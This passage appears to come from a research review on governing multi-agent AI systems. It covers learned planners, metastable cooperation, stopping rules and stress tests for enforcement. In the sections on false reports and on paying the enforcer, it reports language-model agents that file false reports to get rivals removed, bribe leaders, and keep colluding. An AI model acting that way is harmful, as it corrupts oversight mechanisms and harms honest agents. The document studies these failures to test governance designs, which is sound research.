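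The researchers closely approximated the planner's decisions by blending equal splitting, proportional splitting and a share reserved for the individual at the centre of the pool. Suppose the centre contributes 2 units, one neighbour contributes 4 and another contributes nothing, and the pool grows from 6 to 9. With weights of 60% on proportional splitting, 30% on equal splitting and 10% on the centre's share, the centre receives 3.6, the contributing neighbour 4.5 and the defector 0.9. Contributors receive larger payouts, but the defector also gets a share, which may keep it able to cooperate later.

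In the best version of this rule, the weights depend on how rich the group is and how many neighbours its central individual has. Individuals with few neighbours sometimes keep a larger share of their own pool. Those with a moderate number mostly split theirs in proportion to contributions, but more equally when resources are scarce. Hubs share rich pools more equally.

The readable rule was more robust than the trained planner it came from. Oin and colleagues tested both on newly generated networks for 20,000 steps, although training episodes had lasted only 200. On two of the four types of network, the planner did well at first, then deteriorated. The readable rule kept cooperation high on all four and kept inequality about as low as equal splitting would if everyone cooperated. A simpler version that ignored the number of neighbours worked well only on networks where everyone had the same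 number.

The individuals in these simulations copy neighbours that earn more, so the result still needs testing on agents that learn from their own rewards.

### Choosing a reputation norm

A planner can also choose the norm by which agents judge each other. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) reports early results from a population of 100 agents, each of which always cooperates, always defects, or helps only partners with good reputations. The planner sees a sample of interactions but not the agents' strategies. It then picks one of 16 norms, and one agent may switch strategy, usually by imitating a more successful agent. The planner's reward is the cooperation rate.

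After 2 million training steps, planners that saw only one interaction before choosing each norm did about as well as random choice. Planners that saw up to 1,000 interactions generally did better, but still worse than keeping stern judging or image scoring as the norm throughout.

The population often gets stuck near universal defection, where the planner keeps encountering the same situation and can forget what it learned in others. Training the planner on several populations in parallel helped by giving it more varied experience. But if almost every agent either always cooperates or always defects, no norm makes much difference, because hardly any agents act on reputations. In that case, seed agents might help more than a better norm.

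### Learned rules compared with fixed rules

The main advantage of a learned rule is that it can fit a complicated setting. In Gather-Trade-Build, repeated training runs in the same setting produced similar tax schedules, with a median distance of 0.15, compared with 0.57 across different settings. The planner therefore responded consistently to each economy, but a schedule trained for one may suit another badly. Retraining also takes a lot of computation; according to Rawat, the original experiments took several thousand GPU hours.

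A learned rule also depends heavily on how the designer measures welfare. Suppose four agents earn 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins without taxes, and a tax changes their final incomes to 15, 15, 15 and 35. Total income falls from 100 to 80, but equality rises from 0.4 to 0.75, so equality multiplied by total income rises from 40 to 60. A planner trained to maximize that product would adopt the tax, while one trained to maximize total income would reject it. In the experiments, total income was always highest without taxes.

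The choice of welfare objective can also affect systems that use language models. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an outer system chooses the prompts, feedback and tools for a language model that writes policies for agents in social dilemmas. The outer system gave the model different kinds of information depending on which welfare objective it was optimizing.

Learned rules are often hard to explain, even when they are easy to read. Zheng and colleagues could offer no intuitive reason why their schedule of seven tax rates taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than those just above or below. Learned rules are also harder to check than a fixed fine if the planner can change the rates every year, because developers can't be sure which rule their agents will face.

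A trained planner is most useful when the designer can simulate the agents but can't calculate how they will respond to each other. Even then, it may be better to use the planner to find a good rule than to leave it in charge. The designer can simplify that rule, test it on new populations, and then keep it fixed. Agents could still game a fixed rule, for example by shifting income between years, but they would no longer gain by hiding their skills to influence the next rule. But a fixed rule can't respond if the agents or their environment change, so the designer would have to keep checking that it still works.

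## How long to train before judging a rule

A person designing a rule, like a trained planner, can judge it too early. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishment experiments, third-party punishment had the highest total reward at episode 400, but direct punishment later overtook it.

Learning agents can pass through a metastable phase, a long stretch of training that looks settled but later breaks down. Waiting until the curves flatten may therefore not be long enough to judge a rule.

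### Cooperation that lasted two million steps

Goll and colleagues found such phases without any governance. Their two Q-learners played the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.8 and Boltzmann exploration at temperature 1. The learners had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could deliberately retaliate.

In one run, the agents started out cooperating 90% and 70% of the time. Within a few hundred steps they seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps before it collapsed. One agent then defected almost always while the other cooperated about a quarter of the time, and eventually the pair began to oscillate and never stopped. In another run, with starting rates of 50% and 48%, the agents went straight to the lopsided phase and began oscillating after about 70,000 steps.

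Earlier mathematical models of Q-learning underestimate how long these agents take to settle. They predict a few hundred steps because they assume that an agent updates all its estimates at every step, when it actually updates only the one for its latest action.

### The lag in rarely chosen actions

With a learning rate of 0.01, each update closes 1% of the gap between an estimate and its target. If the target stays fixed, half the gap remains after 69 updates and 5% after about 300. It takes 69 steps to halve the gap for an action the agent takes at every step, but about 69,000 for an action it takes once in a thousand steps.

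The Boltzmann rule makes the lag worse because agents choose an action less often when its estimated value is low. When two agents cooperate constantly at a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to each of them. Defecting once against such a partner is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so an agent with accurate estimates would prefer to defect. But a learning agent's estimate for cooperation rises to 15 fairly quickly, while its estimate for defection barely moves.

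Suppose the estimate for defection has reached only 3. The gap of 12 means the agent defects about once in 160,000 steps. Each defection raises the estimate by about 0.14, which makes the next one slightly more likely. The estimate therefore takes roughly 1.3 million steps to catch up, the same order of magnitude as the cooperative phase in the first run.

The long cooperative phases also depend on the starting estimates. They did not appear when Goll and colleagues set these around 25, the most an agent could ever earn after discounting. This is probably because both actions at first earn less than the agent estimated, so it keeps switching between them and learns about both.

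### When there is no convergence to wait for

The equations that Goll and colleagues derived for these agents have a single equilibrium, at which each agent cooperates about 23% of the time. With a discount factor below about 0.75, the agents reach it from any starting point. Above that, any difference between their starting policies leads to a permanent cycle.

The cycle works as follows, starting from the lopsided phase.

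1. Agent 2 defects almost always, so its estimate for cooperation lags. As this estimate slowly catches up, agent 2 cooperates more.
2. Agent 1 now earns more whatever it does. It defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defection rises first, and it almost stops cooperating.
3. Agent 2 therefore earns less by defecting. Its estimate for defection falls quickly, and it cooperates even more.
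4. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats.

A high discount factor probably causes this by increasing the temporary error that arises when the estimate for one action lags behind the other. The correct estimates for both actions include the same future reward, so the discount factor doesn't change which action is better. But when future reward changes, the estimate for the more frequent action reflects the change first. The resulting error grows with the future part of each estimate. If an agent earns a constant reward, that part is γ/(1 − γ) times the reward, which is one times the reward at γ = 0.5 and four times at γ = 0.8. The threshold of 0.75 applies at temperature 1 and differs at other temperatures.

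In the equations, agents with identical starting policies still converge, but real learners take random actions and soon differ. Even then, convergence can be impractically slow. From an equal start at 90% cooperation, it took 40 million steps according to a figure caption in the paper, but 4 billion according to the text.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that two Q-learners without memory that explore at a constant, very low rate spend almost all their time in the long run at the Nash equilibrium as exploration becomes rarer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Cooperation is temporary, but it can last a very long time. In simulated price competition, the time until it ended grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents eventually defected even when exploiting a cooperator yielded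 only 7% more than cooperating.

These agents end in defection, while those of Goll and colleagues end in cycles, probably because these agents explore much less. Neither result covers agents that remember past rounds, which can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's defections.

Xu and Zhao's results also make it hard to reuse a training length from one experiment in another. Agents needed a certain number of exploratory moves, so those that explored half as often needed about twice as many steps. The learning rate's effect was more complicated. At a high discount factor, lowering the rate first increased the number of steps needed, then reduced it sharply, then increased it again.

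### What the lag could do to a test of governance

Neither study tested a governance rule, so the implications for governance are inferences. The simplest is that researchers could credit a useless rule for cooperation that is only a metastable phase. If a researcher had added such a rule to the first run by Goll and colleagues and stopped training after a million steps, the agents would have been cooperating almost constantly. A matched run without the rule would have shown that the rule wasn't the cause.

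The lag can also make one rule look better than another that creates the same incentives. Suppose two ε-greedy agents with a discount factor of 0.8 have learned to defect, and each cooperates only when exploring, once in a thousand steps. They estimate the value of defecting at 5 and of cooperating at 4. A fine of 3 for defecting and a bonus of 3 for cooperating would each make the immediate reward for cooperating higher than the reward for defecting, by 1 against a cooperator and by 2 against a defector.

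| | Fine of 3 for defecting | Bonus of 3 for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **What has to change** | Estimate for defection falls from 5 to below 4 | Estimate for cooperation rises from 4 to above 5 |
| **Updates needed** | 35 | 41 |
| **Steps needed** | 35 | About 41,000 |

The fine affects an action the agents take constantly, while the bonus affects one they rarely take. After 10,000 steps, the fine would already have led the agents to try cooperation regularly, and the bonus would appear to have failed.

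Reputation and the threat of lost cooperation depend on patient agents, meaning those with a high discount factor, but a high discount factor also produced the permanent cycles in the memoryless pair. Agents that respond to reputations face a different learning problem, so someone would have to test whether they cycle too.

### How often a rule can change

The lag also limits how quickly a planner can revise a rule. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated economy where 100 workers chose their working hours under a planner's income tax. The workers and the planner were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The model's weights were fixed, so the agents adapted only through their prompts, which contained recent results and hints, for example that working less had lowered a worker's utility.

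The table shows how the time between tax changes affected welfare, measured as a share of the highest welfare a planner could achieve given how workers respond.

| Steps between tax changes | Total steps | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 310 | 62.3% |
| **16** | 600 | 64.9% |
| **64** | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| **128** | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| **256** | 6,000 | 90.0% |

The paper's text gives the shortest intervals as 5 and 10 steps, also with welfare below 65%. After a tax change, the workers' utility stopped improving within about 120 steps, so an interval of 128 steps was long enough, and doubling it brought no further gain.

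The runs with short intervals were also much shorter overall, which may explain part of the difference. They still included nearly 40 tax changes each, compared with about 23 in the run with the longest interval, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain why the planners with short intervals failed.

The figure of 128 steps doesn't transfer to agents that learn from rewards. A prompted model can respond to a new tax as soon as it reads about it. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.01 needs 120 updates to close about 70% of the gap between its old value estimate and the new value, and an action it takes once in a thousand steps would probably get no update in 128 steps. Researchers can still use the same method, which is to measure how long agents take to adapt before deciding how often to change the rule.

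### Exploration can help or hurt

If rarely chosen actions cause the lag, more exploration might seem to be the cure. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, worked out when this is true for actor–critic learners. Their agents receive a bonus for keeping their policies random, with a weight η that sets how much they explore. If z is the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, and D is how much more cooperation is currently worth than defection, the policy changes at a rate of:

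D − ηz

Without exploration (η = 0), an early preference for defection lasts until later experience outweighs it. Exploration makes old preferences fade unless current values keep supporting them, and the policy settles where z = D/η. If D were fixed at 3, the agent would cooperate 88% of the time at η = 1.5 but only 63% at η = 5.5.

The researchers tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each agent 4. Any defection moves the pair into a degraded state that pays nothing and has a 5% chance of recovering each round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and exploration set to η = 0.5, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them did, except those that never took one of the actions. Increasing exploration further weakened cooperation again.

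Exploration helped here because the threat of the degraded state already made cooperation worthwhile for patient agents. It made a good equilibrium easier to reach but could not have created one. The analysis also assumes that value estimates adapt much faster than policies. This assumption removes the lag that drives the cycles in Goll and colleagues' study, where agents cycled even though they explored constantly.

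More exploration can also destroy cooperation. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by one neural network. As they increased exploration, cooperation collapsed, most severely where the temptation to defect was strong. Every agent's random actions fed into the same estimates, and the network became worse at telling cooperative situations from defecting ones. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, made the collapse less severe. So did showing agents how far training had progressed and how much the population was exploring.

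Exploration is therefore one more setting to vary when testing a rule. If a rule works at only one level of exploration, a researcher can't credit the rule alone for the result.

### Fix the stopping rule first

A researcher who decides when to stop training while watching the results can make almost any governance rule look good, especially if cooperation rises and falls in cycles. Researchers should therefore write down the stopping criterion before training starts and use the same one for every governance rule they compare.

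It is reasonable to judge a rule once the policies and value estimates have stayed within a set range for a set period, and the agents have tried every important action often enough in that period for its estimate to be meaningful. With a learning rate of 0.01, that could mean 300 tries. If agents take an action once in a thousand steps, the period has to last about 300,000 steps.

An estimate that is never updated looks stable. Goll and colleagues recommend watching all the estimates, not only the policy, because a slow drift in one of them may be the only sign of trouble. Xu and Zhao go further and define convergence by the estimates. In their simulations, training has converged once the estimate for every other action is below what the agent would earn by staying at the equilibrium, so that no single exploratory move can dislodge the agent.

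Even a good stopping rule can end training before a long phase is over. Such a rule is also harder to apply to neural networks, where one update changes many estimates at once and the number of times an action has been tried is only a rough guide to the accuracy of its estimate.

### Start from several policies

Goll and colleagues saw two million steps of cooperation from one starting point and none from another, with the same payoffs and learning rule. Repeating a run from the same starting point with different random seeds would show how much chance affects the result, but could miss the effect of the starting point.

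Useful starting points include agents that act at random, agents that have already learned to defect, and agents that have already learned to cooperate. The first two test whether the rule can create cooperation, and the third tests whether the rule can preserve it. Some runs should start the agents with different policies, because identical ones can hide cycles, and some should start with high value estimates.

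Training from only a few starting policies can miss a rare failure. If 20% of starting policies lead to defection, five random starts will miss all of them 33% of the time, and ten will miss them 11% of the time.

### Compare rules at several checkpoints

Training longer can reverse a ranking. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studied 448 agents that always produced a shared resource and 192 that only consumed it. The agents used Q-learning to decide where to move on a ring of 64 patches, and crowding lowered everyone's payoff. At each checkpoint, Zhang and Zhao froze the policies and measured welfare in a fresh simulation.

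| | Episode 200 | Episodes 1,400–1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only producers learn** | 1,759 | 1,731 |
| **Both types learn** | 1,977 | 1,587 |

The later figures come from three runs per condition. From episode 20 onwards, welfare in the long runs was always below about 2,199, the level agents produced by moving at random.

Zhang and Zhao also tested a governance rule, a toll that charged agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others. With both types of agent learning, the toll raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203. But they measured this only at 200 episodes, before the ranking of the two conditions without a toll had reversed. With more training, the toll's advantage might grow, since welfare without it kept falling, or the agents might find ways around it.

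Checkpoints can also show when a rule begins to affect cooperation. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a language model trained on group rewards contributed 81% of its endowment to a public good at training step 100 but 31% at step 150. With punishment, it contributed at least 94% throughout.

Goll and colleagues describe two phases, one lasting 70,000 steps and the other two million, so checkpoints should get further apart as training continues, for example at 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 steps. Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss a cycle. If cooperation rises and falls every 20,000 steps, measurements taken every 20,000 steps will all fall at the same point in the cycle. Averaging over a window around each checkpoint reduces this risk.

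Freezing the policies lets researchers measure cleanly what the agents have learned so far, but not whether they would keep it if learning continued. Weng and Lee also switched learning off before measuring cooperation, so their results describe the policies at the end of training but don't show how long those policies would last.

### Train a newcomer against the frozen population

A more direct test of stability is to freeze the population, replace one agent with a new learner, and train the newcomer for its own reward under the same rule. If it learns to defect and gets more reward than the agent it replaced, the cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the first run by Goll and colleagues, a newcomer trained during the long cooperative phase would have found, well before cooperation broke down, that defecting gave a reward of 5 per round instead of 3.

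*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports two tests in which a new agent trains against a frozen partner, one that no longer learns. In a game called Trust-and-Split, a small language model trained by reinforcement learning steadily learned to exploit a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. When the frozen partner had learned a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, using a method called Advantage Alignment, the new agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

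A newcomer's failure to profit is weaker evidence than its success, because a better learner might have profited. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which used this test on a program that plays liar's poker, treats the newcomer's profit as a lower bound on what a better learner could earn. The newcomer also needs enough training of its own, from more than one starting point.

A trained newcomer can also be too easy to deter. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measured how much a defector could take from a group of six, on a scale where 1 is a fair share and 6 is what it takes from an unprotected group. A trained defector took only 1.20 to 1.51 from the best-protected agents, because it backed off when they contested its claims. A scripted defector that never backed off took more when contests were costly. The test should therefore include both kinds of defector. It should also include pairs of newcomers,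 since two agents might profit from defecting together when one alone would not.

Testing a newcomer against frozen agents can also make a population look more vulnerable to defection than it is. Frozen agents still retaliate if their policies already include retaliation, but they can't learn new ways to do it. If they were still learning, they might make defection less rewarding for the newcomer than cooperation.

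### Withdraw the rule

Removing a rule partway through training shows whether the agents still need it. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) did this in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* with a planner that learned to reward and punish two agents. They ran the planner for 4,000 episodes, switched it off, and trained the agents for 4,000 more. The table shows how often both agents cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

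| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Chicken has greed but no fear. Cooperation needed the planner permanently in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the stag hunt it needed the planner only until the agents had learned to coordinate. Without the first column, a researcher might see in the last column that cooperation survived in the stag hunt and conclude that the planner had done nothing.

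Cooperation can also persist after a rule is removed because agents haven't yet learned the new value of defecting. Suppose two ε-greedy agents cooperate under a fine of 3 for defecting, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01. They value cooperation at 15 and defection at 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14. When the fine ends, defection becomes worth 17, but an agent has to defect 41 times before its estimate of that value passes 15. If it defects once in a thousand steps, the withdrawal test has to run for more than 41,000 steps to show a change in behavior.

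Language models that are only prompted have a similar problem, because their history stays in the prompt. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents that had been rewarded for colluding still colluded in 78% of episodes after the rewards stopped without notice, compared with 83% when the rewards continued. DeepSeek and Gemini pairs colluded every time in both conditions. In a control, agents with a record of following one rule changed their behaviour when given a new one, so simple repetition can't fully explain the collusion. A test of governance could include a similar control by reversing an incentive as well as removing it.

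### Reporting a run that never settles

Some runs will reach the end of the training budget without meeting the stopping rule. Dropping them would bias the results towards whichever governance rule has the most runs that settle. Reporting only their final cooperation rate would make the result depend on where in the cycle of rising and falling cooperation they stopped.

It is better to report how many runs failed to settle, and to average cooperation and welfare over a period chosen in advance that covers several full cycles. The highest and lowest values and the cycle length are also useful. The same figures for runs without the rule would show whether the rule caused the cycling, made it milder, or had no effect.

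Each run should be plotted separately. If twenty runs cycle out of step with each other, their average can be almost flat, which would look like convergence.

Results should also be reported separately for each agent. In the lopsided phase of the ungoverned Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent that cooperates 27% of the time earns about 0.73 a round, and its partner earns about 2.08. If the agents take turns in these roles, their long-run averages will be similar. But a developer who stops training during this phase and deploys the agents makes the inequality permanent.

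Similarly, a run that is still cooperating at the end of the training budget shows only that cooperation had not broken down after, say, a million steps. Even if all twenty runs are still cooperating at that point, the true share that would break down within a million steps could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The runs also provide no direct evidence about the second million steps.

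## Measuring success and testing for abuse

A high cooperation rate after training doesn't prove that a rule works. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, the mechanism that produced the most cooperation also produced the lowest total reward. A rule can also do well on every measure and then fail when the agents meet unfamiliar agents, or when some agents use the rule to harm their rivals.

### More cooperation, less welfare

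Suppose a designer tries two fines in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, using the good detector from earlier, which flags 80% of defectors and 10% of cooperators. Agents meet at random, and the fines collected go to nobody. The mild fine is 3, just above the 2.86 needed to make cooperation the better choice. Because the advantage is small, only 80% of agents learn to cooperate. With the harsh fine of 10, 95% cooperate.

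| Average per agent and round | Mild fine | Harsh fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation rate** | 80% | 95% |
| **Reward from the game** | 2.76 | 2.95 |
| **Chance of a fine** | 24% | 13.5% |
| **Loss to fines** | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| **Reward after fines** | 2.04 | 1.60 |

An agent earns 0.19 more in the game under the harsh fine than under the mild one, but loses 0.63 more in fines. If the fines went back to the agents, the ranking would reverse, with 2.95 under the harsh fine and 2.76 under the mild one. A welfare figure therefore means little unless the researcher states who receives the fines, who pays for monitoring, and whether the total includes harm to outsiders. SWARM's apparent collapse in welfare came largely from how it counted that harm.

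### Who gains, who works and what survives

Total reward doesn't show how evenly agents share it. The Gini coefficient measures this by dividing the average gap between two agents' rewards by twice the average reward. Suppose four agents in Cleanup earn 12 each, and the fifth, which does all the cleaning, earns 2. The coefficient is only 0.16, although the cleaner earns a sixth as much as each of the others. Researchers should therefore report the lowest individual reward too. Coefficients from different studies may not be comparable, because the maximum with five agents is 0.8 and some studies rescale it to 1.

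Knowing who does the work also helps. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of five prompted language models in versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, they calculated the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5.

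For nearly every model, the number fell over five trials. This could mean useful specialisation or free-riding, and total cleaning distinguishes the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept the river clean and their rewards high. Four other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less.

When agents share a resource, a short test can favour those that use it up fastest. Guo and colleagues therefore recorded when each team ate its last apple. No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial of 400 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 teams lasted longest, but from the third trial on, most of their agents had concluded that rivals would take whatever they left.

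Finally, results need to include the spread across random seeds. Guo and colleagues used three seeds per model. With three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, compared with about half a standard deviation for 20 runs. Counting each agent as a separate sample doesn't help, because five agents in one run share the same history.

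### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that trained together may cooperate only because they have adapted to each other's behavior. To test this, a designer can keep the governance rule in place and replace some of the agents with ones that were trained separately.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced the best-known version of this test. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, freeze their policies, and then add a background population of separately trained agents. As *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, the tested agents already know the game, so the test isolates how they cope with new partners.

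| Test | Who plays | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident** | Mostly tested agents, with a few strangers | Whether a few defectors can exploit the group |
| **Visitor** | Mostly strangers, with one or a few tested agents | Whether the agents can follow other agents' conventions |
| **Universalization** | Copies of a single tested agent | Whether success depends on a division of labour |

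The 2021 experiments covered 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Selfish agents trained on their own reward, while "prosocial" versions trained on the group's average reward. In a stag hunt, prosocial versions of two learning algorithms did about as well as the selfish ones in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. An agreement to share rewards might have the same weakness when agents meet partners that aren't part of it.

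Leibo and colleagues also measured how the strangers fared. This matters for governance because a rule could raise the trained group's reward by helping it exploit outsiders. Melting Pot was built to compare learning algorithms, so a designer testing a rule would have to run each scenario with and without the rule.

Researchers still run these tests on trained agents. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, pairs an agent with a cooperator, a defector and a partner that mixes the two, for 100 episodes each.

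Others have adapted the idea to language models. In a 2024 contest, 25 teams wrote programs that guided the same small model, Gemma 2, through text-based negotiations, strikes and alliances with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents did worse in scenarios that required them to discourage antisocial behaviour, which is a bad sign for rules that rely on peer enforcement. Current models are far more capable, though, so the scores are dated.

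Guo and colleagues put five different models in one team. In the Cleanup game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of its partners almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the harvesting game, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with the other models. The same agent can therefore look generous or greedy depending on its partners and the game.

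A good score might only show that the designer chose easy partners for the test, and no set of partners can represent everyone an agent might meet. Keeping the test partners secret during development helps. Several contest participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, a gap nobody would have noticed from the practice scenarios alone. The unfamiliar partners should also include newcomers trained to exploit the group, as in the earlier test of stability. A designer should report results separately for each type of partner, because an average can hide a very poor result against defectors.

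### False reports

Strangers may also exploit the rule. Ye and Steinhardt tested this with language models in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and sanctioned agents were permanently removed.

Half the agents in each population were "bad". Some of these had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were prompted to win at all costs, in some cases with hints or instructions to abuse the reporting system. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight seeds. None of the agents had trained under the enforcement rule.

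At first, any report was enough to remove its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, where losing any competitor helped them, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports without being told to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same models mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. The table shows how well each one removed violators without removing compliant agents when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

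| Mechanism | Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Checked** | A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Backfire** | Also removes the reporter if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **RepVote** | Weights each report by the reporter's reliability before deciding whether to check it | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
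| **EscRepVote** | As RepVote, but each further false report costs more reliability | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance in the chatbot setting because it removed good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, so it is a sensible choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

In RepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a reliability of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), so a new agent starts at 0.67. EscRepVote replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity. The table compares the two for k = 3.

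| Agent's reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| **4 accurate, 4 false** | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| **20 accurate, 20 false** | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| **19 accurate, 1 false** | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| **950 accurate, 50 false** | 0.95 | 0.20 |

An agent that mixes accurate and false reports keeps a fair reputation under RepVote but loses it under EscRepVote. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time also eventually loses its reputation under EscRepVote (last row), because the penalty for each mistake keeps growing. A 15-round simulation would probably be too short to show this.

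A stress test only has to show what happens if abuse occurs, and the fine-tuned agents found this form of abuse without instructions. The test can't show how common such abuse would be, because the researchers filled half of each population with agents they had corrupted in advance. With fewer bad agents, a larger share of removals would probably be wrongful. MARL still needs an experiment that gives learning agents the option to report each other and tests whether they learn to make false reports through reward alone.

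### When an agent pays the enforcer

Enforcement can also fail if the enforcer has something to gain from leniency. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 public goods games with prompted language models, using GPT-5.6 Luna in half and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the other half. In each game, five players received 10 points a round for 15 rounds. One of them was the leader, who could fine the others, and the fines left the game. With a multiplier of r, the group's welfare in a round was:

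50 + (r − 1) × total contributions − total fines

The researchers told some leaders to maximise only their own earnings, others to maximise the group's earnings as well, and still others to put the group first if the two conflicted. Even before payments were possible, contributions were a poor guide to welfare. Members contributed 7.5 points each under self-interested GPT leaders and 5.7 under group-first ones, but groups with group-first leaders earned slightly more (97 points a round compared with 93). The difference in earnings could be due to chance.

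The researchers then let players offer points to each other, including the leader. GPT leaders were more lenient toward members that offered them points. Self-interested leaders fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing, but 1.8 if they made an offer. Group-first leaders showed the same bias, with fines of 2.3 and 0.7. Claude members rarely offered anything.

In another version, a scripted free-rider contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Public disclosure, a possible remedy, let every player see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and all fines. The table shows how disclosure changed group earnings, with statistically insignificant changes in parentheses.

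| Leader's instructions | GPT, no scripted free-rider | GPT, with free-rider | Claude, no scripted free-rider | Claude, with free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own earnings** | −7.3% | −15.2% | (+3.7%) | −4.5% |
| **Own and group earnings** | (−1.5%) | −12.4% | (+0.8%) | −6.1% |
| **Group first** | (−2.0%) | (−3.5%) | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure clearly helped only when Claude leaders put the group first and no scripted player was free-riding. Members of these groups hardly ever tried to pay the leader, and seeing each other's contributions may have encouraged them to give more. But these groups had earned the least of any without a scripted free-rider before disclosure, and with it they still earned less than Claude groups with other leaders.

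With the scripted free-rider present, disclosure significantly lowered earnings in five of the six cases. In GPT groups with the first two kinds of leader, members could see that paying the leader worked. They cut their contributions by about half and increased their offers to the leader roughly 9 to 13 times. Claude members didn't copy the payments, but in two of the three cases they contributed less, perhaps because they could see someone else contributing nothing.

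Some loss is inevitable when one player stops contributing, so Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much to expect if nobody else reacted. Suppose each contributed point returns 0.5 points to each of five players, and the free-rider would have contributed 5. The group loses 12.5 points in returns but the free-rider keeps 5, so the net loss is 7.5 points, or 1.5 per player. In GPT groups with self-interested leaders, actual losses exceeded the expected loss by 2.3% of earnings without disclosure and by 12.1% with it.

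This result doesn't show that transparency is harmful in general. Members received a lot of information but couldn't replace a corrupt leader. The experiment also disclosed everything at once, so it can't show which information caused the harm. Baltaji and Varshney acknowledge this second limitation and suggest disclosing items selectively. They also cite work by Seyedin and colleagues in which leaders faced elections and full disclosure did hold them to their promises. The experiment still shows that disclosure needs testing like any other rule, preferably together with a way for members to act on what they see.

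### Testing the model together with its institution

These results depended on both the model and the rule, so testing either alone would have missed them. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make this argument in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They propose evaluating the "model-in-institution" in repeated dilemmas while varying the model, task, resource, group make-up, form of enforcement and ways to repair damage. Their goal is to sustain beneficial cooperation, which doesn't always mean maximising cooperation. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, similarly proposes running matched populations under different institutions.

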